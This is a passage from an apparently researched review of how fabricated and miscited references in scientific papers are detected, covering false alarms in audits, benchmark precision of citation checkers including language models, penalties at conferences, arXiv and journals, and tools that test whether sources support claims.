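A second error was in how the software extracted DOIs. It recognised a DOI by its opening digits and then accepted any letters, digits, dots and slashes that followed, so when the PDF had lost the space after a DOI, the software joined the next words to it. In one case it looked up a DOI with "URL" and a web address attached. The lookup failed, and the software labelled a correct identifier as hallucinated. Of 154 citations that version 1 classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had been cut short.

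For version 2, İlter read the references from the papers' source files, which arXiv makes available, and used a stricter rule for recognising DOIs. A title counted as a match only if it was at least 85% similar to the one in the record and every important word in it had a close counterpart there. The word check would catch the swap of "wards" for "shifts" in the earlier example. İlter then traced each of the 939 citations that version 1 had flagged.

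| What the 939 flagged citations were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works that the new software verified | 652 |
| Real works with wrong identifiers, non-academic sources or references not checked | 42 |
| References that İlter reviewed by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| Text that matched no reference in the authors' files | 208 |

None of the 939 was a fabrication, but the new audit did find fabrications among other references. The software could check 9,012 scholarly references. It verified 8,645 and found that another 41 were real works with faulty identifiers. İlter reviewed the remaining 326 and judged 13 to be fabricated, which is 0.14% of the 9,012 (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Nine of the 13 were in papers from which version 1 had extracted nothing. The other four were in a paper from which it had extracted text, but none of that text matches them.

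The first audit's false alarms could therefore be mistaken for a real finding, and its detection rate was zero. Its total was wrong by a factor of more than 100, and its results were no help in identifying suspect references.

Extracting references from PDFs does not always cause errors this large. Zhao and colleagues extracted the references in 2,201 papers from both the PDFs and the authors' files, and 93.5% of the combined set appeared in both. But the remaining 6.5% is still about 45 times the fabrication rate in İlter's second audit, so anyone measuring fabrication this rare has to check a sample of the flagged references by hand before reporting a rate.

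Version 2 also has weaknesses. İlter was the only judge, prepared the verdicts with help from an AI assistant, and decided 280 of the 326 cases without an individual search. But those were mostly easier cases, such as papers whose authors matched. The 0.14% figure is in line with the other audits of papers from this period, which makes another error of the same size unlikely.

### What chimeric references get past

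Nine of the 13 fabrications were chimeric references. One cites "ContrastiveMix" as a long conference paper by Lin, Chen and Liu about understanding spoken language. The real ContrastiveMix is a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang about searching across languages. Someone who searched for "ContrastiveMix" would find a real paper at the right conference and might stop checking.

Two other references counted as fabrications give the correct arXiv identifier for the paper they misdescribe. One refers to Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. The other refers to CodeMixBench but lists two extra authors, an altered title and the wrong conference. A checker that only confirmed that the identifier led to a paper would approve both. A reader could also use the identifier to find the intended paper, so these two could reasonably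 be classified as severe metadata errors instead, which would reduce the number of fabrications to 11.

The first round of automatic searches failed to find only five of the 13 fabricated references or matched them to the wrong identifier. The other eight had titles similar enough to a real one to count as partial matches, so a person who reviewed only the clearest failures would have missed them.

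Comparing authors helped only a little. İlter's second round of searches flagged 67 references whose titles resembled a real paper's but whose authors differed. Only four of the 67 were fabricated, and the 67 included only two of the nine chimeric references. For five of the other seven, searching for the altered title didn't find the real paper, so the program had no author list to compare. It classed the remaining two as variant titles because it counted their authors as matching.

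İlter found these references by reading the entries, and some clues appear only when someone reads several together. The two extra names in the CodeMixBench entry appear again on another paper that doesn't exist, and a program that checks each reference separately cannot detect that the same invented people recur. Two entries in a different survey credit pairs of generic names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa", and one author is "The AI Guy". These patterns suggest that a language model produced the entries, although İlter says they do not prove it.

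The audit could also have missed false references that copy a real title exactly. Its first round verified any reference with a close enough title and did not compare the authors, so a real title with an invented author list would not have reached the second round. This combination was the most common kind of traceable error in the collection that Tong and colleagues studied.

### Invented works in the indexes

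All these checks rely on an index listing only works that exist. But Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar cannot match a reference to any document, it may create an entry using only the text of the reference. It labels these entries as citations and shows how many papers cite each one. They are useful for real works that exist only in print, but an invented work can also get one.

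Tay describes a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a human mistake may have started the chain. But the outlets were poor enough that the dates may be wrong. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed. Its evidence was a web page from another journal, which only cited the same nonexistent paper.

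Xu and colleagues found a similar case in a 2024 security paper, which cited an article on using thermal maps to detect malicious changes to computer chips. Google Scholar listed the article because one group of researchers kept citing it, but the cited volume and page numbers did not match the journal's records, and the article was not in its archive. It may have been an internal document that outsiders cannot see, and a checker cannot tell a reference to such a document from an invented one.

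In their audit of 111 million references, Zhao and colleagues accepted a title with no proper record if a citation-only entry had at least three citations, or if the exact title appeared in at least three Google Scholar records. They explain in their supplementary information that a lower limit might let a fabricated reference pass based on the very paper that cited it. They chose lenient rules because they preferred to underestimate the number of fabrications. Lowering the limit from three citations to two did not change the overall trend.

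The rule made sense when most unlisted works with several citations were real. It becomes weaker as people copy invented references, because it stops counting a reference as fabricated once enough papers have repeated it. Tay's nonexistent paper, with 43 citations, would pass easily. Citation-only entries have become much more common since mid-2024 in all four of Zhao and colleagues' collections, and the team warns that this may make fabrications harder to detect.

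According to Tay, two other indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, do not appear to create entries for references they cannot match. They can still attach a false reference to a real paper with a similar title. Google Scholar seems to have done this with a 2021 preprint by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers. Naddaf and Quill report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* that Google Scholar notified Cabanac of a new citation in a dental journal. The cited title resembled the preprint's, but Cabanac did not recognise the reference.

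Even an official source that most people would consider reliable can supply a wrong reference. Xu and colleagues found an incorrect title for AugMix in 16 papers and traced it to the citation button on OpenReview, the website that hosts AugMix's reviews.

An existence check depends partly on the literature it is supposed to check, because an index entry may come from another paper's bibliography. Searching more indexes does not solve this if their entries for a work all come from the same bibliographies. The document itself, the publisher's record or the journal issue's table of contents is better evidence, because it does not depend on whether anyone has cited the work.

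## False alarms, human review and penalties

After its searches, a checker produces a list of doubtful references. Someone then has to find out which are bad, and an editor or conference chair has to decide what happens to the paper. When bad references are rare, most entries on the list are fine, even if the checker seldom makes a mistake.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a checker examines *N* references. With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, it raises *bdN* correct flags and (1 − *b*)*fN* false alarms. Precision is the first number divided by the total, and *N* cancels out:

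precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

On the HALLMARK benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of faulty references and 5.0% of sound ones. If 2% of 10,000 references were faulty, the model would flag about 95 of the 200 faulty ones and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. Only 95 of its 585 flags would be correct, a precision of about 16%.

The same formula is easier to use as a ratio:

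correct flags / false alarms = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*d* / *f*)

At a base rate of 2%, there are 49 good references for every bad one. Gemini's detection rate is about 9.5 times its false positive rate, so an editor can expect about 9.5 correct flags for every 49 false alarms. A low false positive rate does not by itself make flags reliable. A program that only tested whether DOIs worked had the lowest false positive rate in the benchmark, 4.3%, but it caught so few bad references that only 9.4% of its flags would be correct at this base rate.

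Kim and colleagues treat 2% as a realistic base rate for a conference, but that is probably too high. Audits of published papers suggest that between a few dozen and a few hundred references per 100,000 are fabricated. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 papers under review. If those papers had about 50 references each, 50 fabrications would be 0.3%. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, only SSRN and the manuscripts that arXiv rejected had rates near 2%. The rate that Kim and colleagues measured on real submissions was indistinguishable from zero.

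If 0.2% of references are bad, Gemini's precision falls to 1.9%, so one flag in 53 is correct. For half of all flags to be correct, the detection rate would have to be 499 times the false positive rate, so a checker that caught 90% of bad references could wrongly flag only about one good reference in 550.

The effect on a whole paper is just as severe. Suppose a paper has 50 genuine references and the checker wrongly flags each with a probability of 5%. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false flags is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. So 92% of such papers would receive at least one false flag, and the average would be 2.5 per paper. To reduce the share of papers with a false flag to 5%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. In practice errors cluster, because the same gaps in databases affect several references in a paper, so the false flags would be concentrated in fewer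 papers. Even so, a conference that rejected papers because of a single unreviewed flag would reject many papers by careful authors.

### What HALLMARK found

HALLMARK contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are real. Nearly all the real ones are papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty references by altering real ones, for example by giving a paper another paper's authors. Language models wrote some of the others, and 108 are fabrications from published papers. The researchers tested a DOI lookup, 12 language models that had to judge each reference from memory, and several systems that could search databases.

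The table gives results for some of these on the benchmark's main set of 1,119 references. The precision figures apply the formula above.

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision if 2% are bad | Precision if 0.2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
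| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two-stage cascade with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35.3% | 5.1% |

The false positive rates of the DOI lookup and the 12 models differ by up to a factor of 16. Newer models have since replaced most of the 12, but the arithmetic applies to any checker. It also shows why a developer's test results can mislead an editor. About 54% of the references in the main set are faulty, and nearly nine in ten of Opus 4.7's flags on that set are correct. If only 2% of references were faulty and the model's error rates stayed the same, about one in nine of its flags would be correct.

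Searching databases raised both GPT-5.1's detection rate and its false alarm rate. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although real papers are often missing from some databases. To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues ran the same title searches in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv and changed only the rule for combining the results. When they flagged any reference missing from at least one of the three, the false positive rate was 72.9%. Requiring it to be missing from all three lowered that rate to 4.9%, but also lowered the detection rate from 83.5% to 25.1%, because a title search still finds a match when a reference has a real title but the wrong venue or authors.

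The faults that most models missed were author lists taken from another paper and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. GPT-5.1 caught every reference with placeholder authors, but only 44.8% of those with another paper's authors and 57.7% of those with a slightly altered title. These may not be the most common faults. Kim and colleagues classified 72 fabricated references from published papers and found that 40 were entirely invented, five had a nearly correct title and three had the wrong authors. But their sample includes only fabrications that somebody noticed, and Tong and colleagues found that wrong authors were the most common fault among false references they could trace to a real work.

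Most models also flagged recent papers far too often. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% on papers from 2021 to 2023 to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, showed almost no rise. But 15 of 18 checkers flagged all 35 real preprints from February 2026, which were newer than any model's training data. Results were similar for biomedical papers dated 2026, and in 89% of the false alarms the model's stated reason was that the date was in the future or beyond its training data.

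False alarms therefore fall unevenly on authors. Averaged across the 18 checkers, the false positive rate was 44% for papers from ICML, a machine learning conference, and 9% for papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference. The difference comes from DOIs, not the quality of the papers. Every CVPR paper in the public test sets had a DOI, and no ICML paper did. Authors who cite new work, or work from conferences that do not register DOIs, have to answer more false accusations.

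An editor can't rely on published error rates to stay the same. On a sample of 150 references, GPT-5.1's false positive rate fell from 58% to 21% with shorter instructions. Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% between May and September 2026, even though the model name, instructions and references were the same.

### How far to trust the cascade

The best results came from a cascade, in which a cheap program classifies the easy references and a language model investigates the rest. The program, bibtex-updater, searches several databases for a matching record and for details that contradict the reference. It classified 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which could run up to five searches on each.

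The language model contributed very little to this result. It judged 151 of the 237 references faulty, accepted two and left 84 undecided, which the researchers counted as flagged. If bibtex-updater had flagged every reference it passed to the model, the number flagged would have risen by two. The low false positive rate came almost entirely from bibtex-updater correctly confirming real papers.

That success depends on the benchmark. One of the researchers wrote bibtex-updater, and the team developed it alongside HALLMARK's list of error types, so they present its results as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking. They also included most of the real papers only after finding their titles in at least two databases, which favours any program that searches databases. On a separate set of 152 real biomedical papers, the program could decide only 29% of cases. With Sonnet handling the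 rest, the false positive rate was 18.9%, about five times the rate in the table. At a base rate of 2%, that would reduce precision from 35% to about 10%.

### Rankings depend on what counts as fabricated

In four of HALLMARK's 14 error types, the cited work exists, but the reference names the wrong conference, presents a preprint as a conference paper, leaves out most of the authors, or gives both the wrong venue and the wrong year. These four types make up about a quarter of the faulty references. A copy editor would want to know about all of them, but a conference chair looking for fabrications might regard each flag as a false accusation.

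Kim and colleagues scored 20 checkers both ways on a second set of 831 references. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that does no better than chance. With all 14 types counted as errors, the cascade ranked first with 0.94, and bibtex-updater alone scored 0.74. When flags on the four types counted as false accusations, the cascade fell to 0.67 and bibtex-updater ranked first with 0.69. Sixteen of the 20 checkers changed rank. The cascade lost more because it had flagged 99% of the references of those four types, compared with 60% for bibtex-updater.

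Some of the apparent skill may also come from how the researchers built the test. A simple classifier that looked nothing up and used only features such as text length and the number of authors caught 47% of the four types, with a false positive rate of 4.5%.

Conferences also define hallucinated references differently. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title can be found. Swapped authors and a wrong venue do not count. ICLR also acted on references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", and ACL did not define the term. Citing a real title with invented authors could therefore get a paper rejected at ICLR but not at ICML. Some of the chimeric references in İlter's audit might not count as hallucinated under ICML's rule, since several had titles close to a real one.

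ICML's narrow definition makes wrongful rejections less likely and suits a severe penalty. It also excludes references that credit the wrong people, which a correction notice could fix without any finding of misconduct. References that meet the definition and references that credit the wrong people seem to call for different procedures, which are harder to apply when both are labelled "hallucinated".

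### The human work

Xu and colleagues provide the best measure of how long people take to check the references that software flags as doubtful. Their software flagged 2,530 references in 56,381 conference papers, after they had filtered out text-extraction errors. Reviewers searched for each cited work in Google Scholar, DBLP and publishers' libraries. They compared the details of any work they found with the reference, and recorded the rest as untraceable. Two experts later reviewed every reference judged invalid. Sixteen people needed about a month, an average of 158 flags each.

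The 739 references confirmed as invalid give a precision of 29%, or 24% if only the 603 untraceable ones count. The other 1,791 flags were false alarms, but they made up only about 0.08% of the 2.2 million references and affected at most 3% of papers.

This is far better than any rate in HALLMARK, partly because the software compared only titles. Nobody knows what share of bad references it missed. Still, the result shows that a narrow check can keep false alarms few enough for people to handle, at least if someone removes the extraction errors first.

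A broader check can overwhelm the people who review its flags. Kim and colleagues estimate that bibtex-updater, with eight copies running at once, could process half a million references in roughly 42 hours. That is about the number of references in 10,000 submissions. With a false positive rate of 5.1%, it would wrongly flag about 25,500. At the pace of Xu's team, 16 people would need ten months to clear those. The comparison is rough, since Xu's team had mostly hard cases and may have had other work. But conferences decide on papers within a few months, so even a much faster team would struggle to finish in time.

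Reviewers might also become careless when almost every flag they check turns out to be wrong, though none of these studies measured that. Kim and colleagues recommend showing which databases the software searched and what each returned, so that a reviewer or author can resolve a flag quickly.

### Screening at ICLR and ACL

In November 2025, while papers for its 2026 conference were under review, ICLR told authors that hallucinated references violated its code of ethics and that it would desk-reject papers containing them, meaning reject them without further review. Software that detects AI-written text would help area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of submissions, decide where to look. The conference would act only if a chair found concrete evidence.

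ICLR also built a reference checker that searched several databases and the web. The checker had "a significant false positive rate" (ICLR, 2026). For example, it flagged references in which authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs reviewed the flags first, and the program chairs checked all of them again, so at least three people looked at every paper with a flagged reference. The conference desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and gave authors a way to appeal.

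This procedure accounts for false alarms, because no paper was rejected on the software's output alone. It is hard to judge how well the procedure worked, because ICLR published little data on it. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions for violations of all kinds and attributes the high number partly to references, but its retrospective does not count the reference cases separately. It also gives no figures for flags, false alarms or successful appeals, which other conferences would need to estimate the work involved.

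ACL ran its automated check much later, on accepted papers during the final checks before publication, when authors no longer had to be anonymous. It had already desk-rejected submissions in which reviewers noticed nonexistent references. Senior chairs reviewed every flagged reference by hand. They found more than 100 papers that cited nonexistent literature and rejected them all.

The program chairs acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. Affected authors must resubmit through the normal process and cannot keep their place by correcting the reference. The chairs applied the rule whether a person or a language model had written the reference, so they did not have to prove how it got there.

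Because the check came late, reviewers had already spent time on these papers, and authors lost work that had passed review on its merits. A check at submission would have caught the same references before review began. But it would also have covered papers that reviewers later rejected, producing more false alarms for the chairs to sort out.

### Suspension from arXiv

Rejection affects only one paper, but arXiv now bans authors for a year if they submit a language model's output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy in May 2026. FlowingData (2026) quotes the reasoning that if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check what a language model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". The Next Web describes the ban as the first formal penalty by a major preprint platform for unchecked AI output.

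arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave CERN Courier (2026) more detail. Evidence can include citations to nonexistent papers, or a note from the model telling the author to fill in real numbers. A detection algorithm identifies suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. After the year, authors can ask for reinstatement. In some cases arXiv will then accept only peer-reviewed work from them, typically for three submissions.

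Every co-author who agreed to be listed is normally liable. This gives each of them a reason to check the references, but it also punishes people who had no part in writing them. arXiv leaves collaborations with thousands of members to identify and discipline whoever submitted the paper.

The high standard of proof protects authors from false alarms. A leftover instruction from a chatbot would probably be incontrovertible evidence, but a missing database record would hardly qualify. The standard also limits how many authors arXiv can punish, and those it catches will tend to be the most careless. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity experts supported the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to enforce it at scale.

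### Retractions and court sanctions

Journals have a harder decision after publication, because readers may already have used the paper. *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了* (李想俣 and 梅宝, 2026) describes three retractions. In one, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026, nine months after publishing it. Most of its dozen or so references could not be found. The authors said they had asked Microsoft's Copilot to convert a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. The commentary also contained an AI-generated figure, which broke another of the journal's rules.

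If that account is right, the authors began with identifiers for real papers, and the software turned them into references to papers that do not exist. An editor could have asked for the identifiers and printed a correction. But a reader of the published commentary could not trace its sources, and the editor would have had to trust authors who had already failed to check their work.

The other two cases involved consequences beyond the paper or problems beyond its references. *China Population and Development Studies* retracted a study of fertility in Hong Kong in December 2025, two months after publication. The senior author, who had asked for the retraction, gave up a post as associate dean. The university began disciplinary proceedings against the first author, a doctoral student. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high-school student who had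 used AI to find and understand sources. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review.

Such cases are rare. At the time of the audit by Topaz and colleagues, journals had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 affected papers. Nearly all authors with a fabricated reference in a biomedical journal therefore faced no penalty, though a few faced a severe one.

Courts have penalised lawyers for the same fault. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented and stood by them after the court questioned whether they existed. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges named as having written the invented opinions. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyers have the expertise and a strong reason to look up every case, whereas a scientific paper seldom has an opponent who reads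 its references before publication.

### Punishment or correction

The argument for strict penalties is that a fabricated reference gives readers reason to doubt the parts of a paper that are harder to check, such as the data analysis. Anyone who looked for the source would have found that it did not exist, so its presence shows that nobody looked. ACL's chairs add that false references contaminate the literature as others copy them. 李想俣 and 梅宝 report that Howard Bauchner of Boston University, whose commentary accompanied the *Lancet* audit, considers inventing references misconduct and believes journals should retract any paper that contains invented references.

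A penalty also gives authors a reason to check their own references, which they can do with much less effort than anyone else because they know what they meant to cite. If an editor only asked for corrections, authors could leave the checking to the editor.

The case for correction is that a flag cannot establish misconduct. Misconduct requires intent, which no comparison of bibliographic details can prove, so Kim and colleagues advise against using checkers to reject papers automatically or to screen authors for misconduct. They want a person to make every decision and an easy appeal, in which an author clears a flag at once by supplying a working identifier. Topaz and colleagues ask journals to correct or retract papers promptly when fabricated references affect the conclusions. Their demand is narrower than Bauchner's and would leave no clear remedy for a false reference in a background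 sentence.

In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis doubts that detection and discipline are the right approach. Current checks are error-prone, so Spinellis proposes that authors embed the official record for each DOI in the paper's file. Software could then compare each record with the registry and the printed reference. This would prevent many formatting failures, such as the one the *PNAS* authors described. It would help less in machine learning, because more than half of the real references in HALLMARK's main set have no DOI.

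Spinellis also argues that most papers have too many references, now that a long bibliography is no longer evidence that an author has studied the field. Spinellis quotes a colleague who called hallucinated references "very much typos" that do not change a paper's conclusions, and takes this as a sign that many citations serve no purpose. Journals could ask for fewer references, each tied to a claim the paper needs. A shorter list would be easier to check, but it would also remove references that lead readers to related work, including work that disagrees with the paper.

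On balance, the evidence favours a graduated response. An author who can immediately name the intended source should be able to correct one garbled reference before review, and the error rates above mean that authors need a chance to reply. A paper with several invented works, or with a chatbot's instructions still in the text, gives much stronger grounds for rejection. However, correction before review works only if conferences run their checks early, and ACL ran its check at the end.

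### Whether penalties deter

A penalty can deter authors only if they think it might apply to them. To use invented figures, suppose that looking up 50 references takes 100 minutes and that an author would give up 200 hours of work to avoid a year's suspension. Checking is worth the time if skipping it carries more than a 0.8% chance of suspension. An author who thinks there is a 5% chance that the manuscript contains a fabricated reference would check if arXiv caught and punished at least one such manuscript in six. But an author who feels sure that the references are fine has no reason to check, however severe the penalty.

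No study has yet measured whether any of these policies reduced fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues' audit ended in August 2025 and Topaz and colleagues' in February 2026, both before arXiv announced its suspensions. ACL's experience is mildly discouraging, since more than 100 accepted papers still contained nonexistent references after the conference had rejected others for the same reason. But the authors may not have known about those rejections, and the number might have been higher without a policy. Lawyers have also continued to cite invented cases since *Mata v. Avianca*, despite wide publicity and further sanctions, so the threat of sanctions does not stop everyone, though it may deter some.

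Some people use the number of papers submitted to arXiv as a substitute measure. Gault (2026) reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, four months after the suspension policy. In October 2026, arXiv limited each researcher to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers for that month, but October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose by less than 1%. More importantly, the total doesn't measure how well authors check their references, because they could submit more papers and check them better, or submit fewer and check them no more than before.

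A proper test would compare the rate of fabricated references on arXiv before and after May 2026 with the rate on a similar site that did not introduce suspensions. The second site is needed because newer language models invent fewer references, so the rate may fall everywhere. Researchers would also need to check a sample of the remaining references against their sources, since an author who fears suspension can pass an existence check by citing any real paper.

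## Checking whether a source supports the claim

A checker has to read the cited source to find quotation errors. Several teams have built programs that try to do this. The programs catch most citations to completely unrelated sources, but they often miss citations to sources that cover the right subject and don't support the claim.

### Working out what the citation is for

In the invented manuscript about night shifts, a checker first has to separate the recommendation that hospitals schedule naps from the claim attributed to Harlow and Pettit, that short naps halve nurses' medication errors.

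Models can fail even to isolate the text that a citation supports. While preparing a test of legal citations for *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) asked a language model to alter only the text that one citation supported. The model often changed text belonging to other citations as well. Verma argues that a model with this weakness will also struggle to isolate the claim when checking a citation.

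The citation may also be some distance from the claim, especially in AI-written reports that give one source at the end of a paragraph. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces mistakes in such reports, has a model look for a citation in the sentence itself, then in the same paragraph or section, then in an earlier section. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule, in which a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it can require a source to support sentences that the writer never based on it.

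Sentences with several references cause the opposite problem, because each source may back only part of the sentence. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delete the parts that belong to the other references before checking one of them. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, lets several sources support a claim jointly, but its judge may not fill in missing premises. For example, suppose a report claims that naps halve nurses' errors, and cites one paper showing that naps make nurses less sleepy and another showing that sleepy nurses make more errors. Together the papers make the claim plausible, but they don't show that errors fall by half.

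### Getting the source

Next, the checker needs the source's full text. Samsonau's program, sciwrite-lint, searches 14 open-access sources and can download about 30 of the 50 works a typical paper cites. Some of the rest are behind paywalls, and some are on websites that people can read but that block software. When Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 web addresses that their tool had been unable to classify, 89% either worked or were accessible to people but blocked to software.

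A program that can't get the full text may rely on the abstract, which can be enough to confirm a paper's main finding but leaves out most of the details that writers cite. Harlow and Pettit's abstract might say that naps "improved alertness and safety" without mentioning that nobody counted medication errors.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BibAgent*, propose another way around paywalls. Their program collects freely available papers that cite the missing source and groups them by what they say about it. Each group *j* gets a vote *v* of +1 if its description supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts the claim and 0 if it does neither. It also gets a weight *γ*, based on how often other papers cite its members and on the standing of their journals. The weights add up to 1, and the total is

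score = Σ *v*ⱼ*γ*ⱼ

The program accepts the citation if the score is above 0.3 and rejects it if the score is below −0.3. It gives no verdict if the score is in between, if fewer than six papers are available, or if the papers disagree too much.

Suppose ten equally weighted papers cite Harlow and Pettit. Nine say the study found fewer medication errors, and one points out that the study never counted errors. The score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the program would probably accept the citation, even though the nine may have copied the mistake from one another. This can happen with a real source. Most papers that cite the 1980 letter about addiction in hospital patients leave out the restriction to hospital patients. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reproduce shared misconceptions. This is a serious limitation because a support check is meant to test whether the common description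 of a source is right.

### Finding the passage

Once it has the full text, BibAgent finds the ten paragraphs closest in meaning to the claim and narrows them to three. A small model processes these paragraphs three sentences at a time and estimates how likely the sentences are to imply or contradict the claim. If either probability exceeds 0.9, the program stops. Otherwise it tries again with the sentences on either side of the citation. If the result is still unclear, it queries a large model several times and takes the majority answer, or leaves the case undecided if fewer than 60% of the answers agree.

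This saves money, because most citations never reach the large model. But checking some claims takes more than three sentences from the source. Harlow and Pettit might report in their results that errors halved, then admit in their discussion that the ward introduced new drug charts in the same month. A program that stops at the first clear match would miss that admission.

Claims about what a source does not contain are harder still to check. If a manuscript says that Harlow and Pettit did not study intensive care, there may be no single passage that confirms it, so the checker has to read the whole paper. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a program that audits AI-written legal answers, lists claims of absence as a known difficulty.

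Giving the model the whole paper doesn't necessarily help. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of adding text from the full paper to its abstract. Adding the ten sentences most similar to the abstract worked better than adding the entire text or the sentences most similar to the claim. Irrelevant text may have distracted the model. But choosing sentences this way favours what the abstract already covers, so it could easily leave out a detail that appears only in the methods section.

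Sometimes the evidence is in a different paper, because the writer cited a review instead of the original study. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that follows a claim back through several papers. To reduce computation, the team trained a smaller network to reproduce the language model's judgements.

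### Deciding how much support is enough

Suppose Harlow and Pettit did count medication errors and found that naps reduced them by a fifth. The source would then support the claim that naps reduce errors, but not that they halve them. *CompareDR* would call this partial support, because the source backs only one component of the claim. Another grader might call it a contradiction, because the source reports a smaller reduction than the claim does.

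Liu and colleagues describe disagreements of this kind between models and human annotators. In one case, the source reported 1,593 annotations in a new dataset and 1,315 in an older one, and the citing sentence said the new dataset had 300 more. The annotators marked this as a numerical error because the difference is 278. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the difference correctly but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation, as many readers would.

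In another case, most of the models were stricter than the annotators. The source described training data for software that classifies users' intentions, and the citing sentence described the data as including "user questions". The annotators thought the source implied this, but five of the eight models tested rejected the citation. GPT-6.1-sol's objection was that this was not explicit in the source.

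### Models catch the wrong source but miss the wrong page

Liu and colleagues gave eight models 1,453 citations, mostly from machine learning. Each came with the relevant passage from the source, so the experiment tested only the final judgement. The models had to label each citation as correct or choose one of nine types of error. The results use F1, a score that reaches 1 only if a model finds every example of a category and never applies the label wrongly.

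When the models reasoned before answering, they scored between 0.92 and 0.99 at recognising passages with no evidence for the claim. They scored only 0.28 to 0.53 on overgeneralised claims and 0.19 to 0.43 on partial support. The partial support scores are uncertain because they are based on just 25 examples.

Liu and colleagues also report average F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97 for separating correct citations from incorrect ones, but these conflict with their other results. They calculated these averages from the same answers by merging the nine types of error into one category. Merging them can't change a model's F1 score for correct citations, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 across models. Even if every model scored perfectly on incorrect citations, their averages would only be 0.89 to 0.93. All eight reported averages exceed their model's limit, so the true performance is probably lower.

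Verma's experiment separates detection rates from false positive rates. It used about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Verma created easy errors by replacing the cited case with an unrelated one, and hard errors by changing only the page number. Verma gave the models only the cited page, or the whole case if the citation had no page number.

All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table shows results for court opinions. In the stricter version, Verma told the models to check that the page itself supported the claim and contained any quoted words.

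| Model | Wrong pages caught | Good citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter instructions | Good citations flagged, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 11.2% | 66.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
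| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.3% | 11.9% | 72.9% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |

Stricter instructions raised detection for every model, but they also raised false alarms. Under the original instructions, if one citation in twelve were bad (roughly the rate of serious errors before language models), about 29% of the flags from GPT-5.4 with reasoning and 45% of those from Opus 4.6 would be correct. These shares are higher than those of most existence checkers at realistic base rates, mainly because quotation errors are much more common than fabrications.

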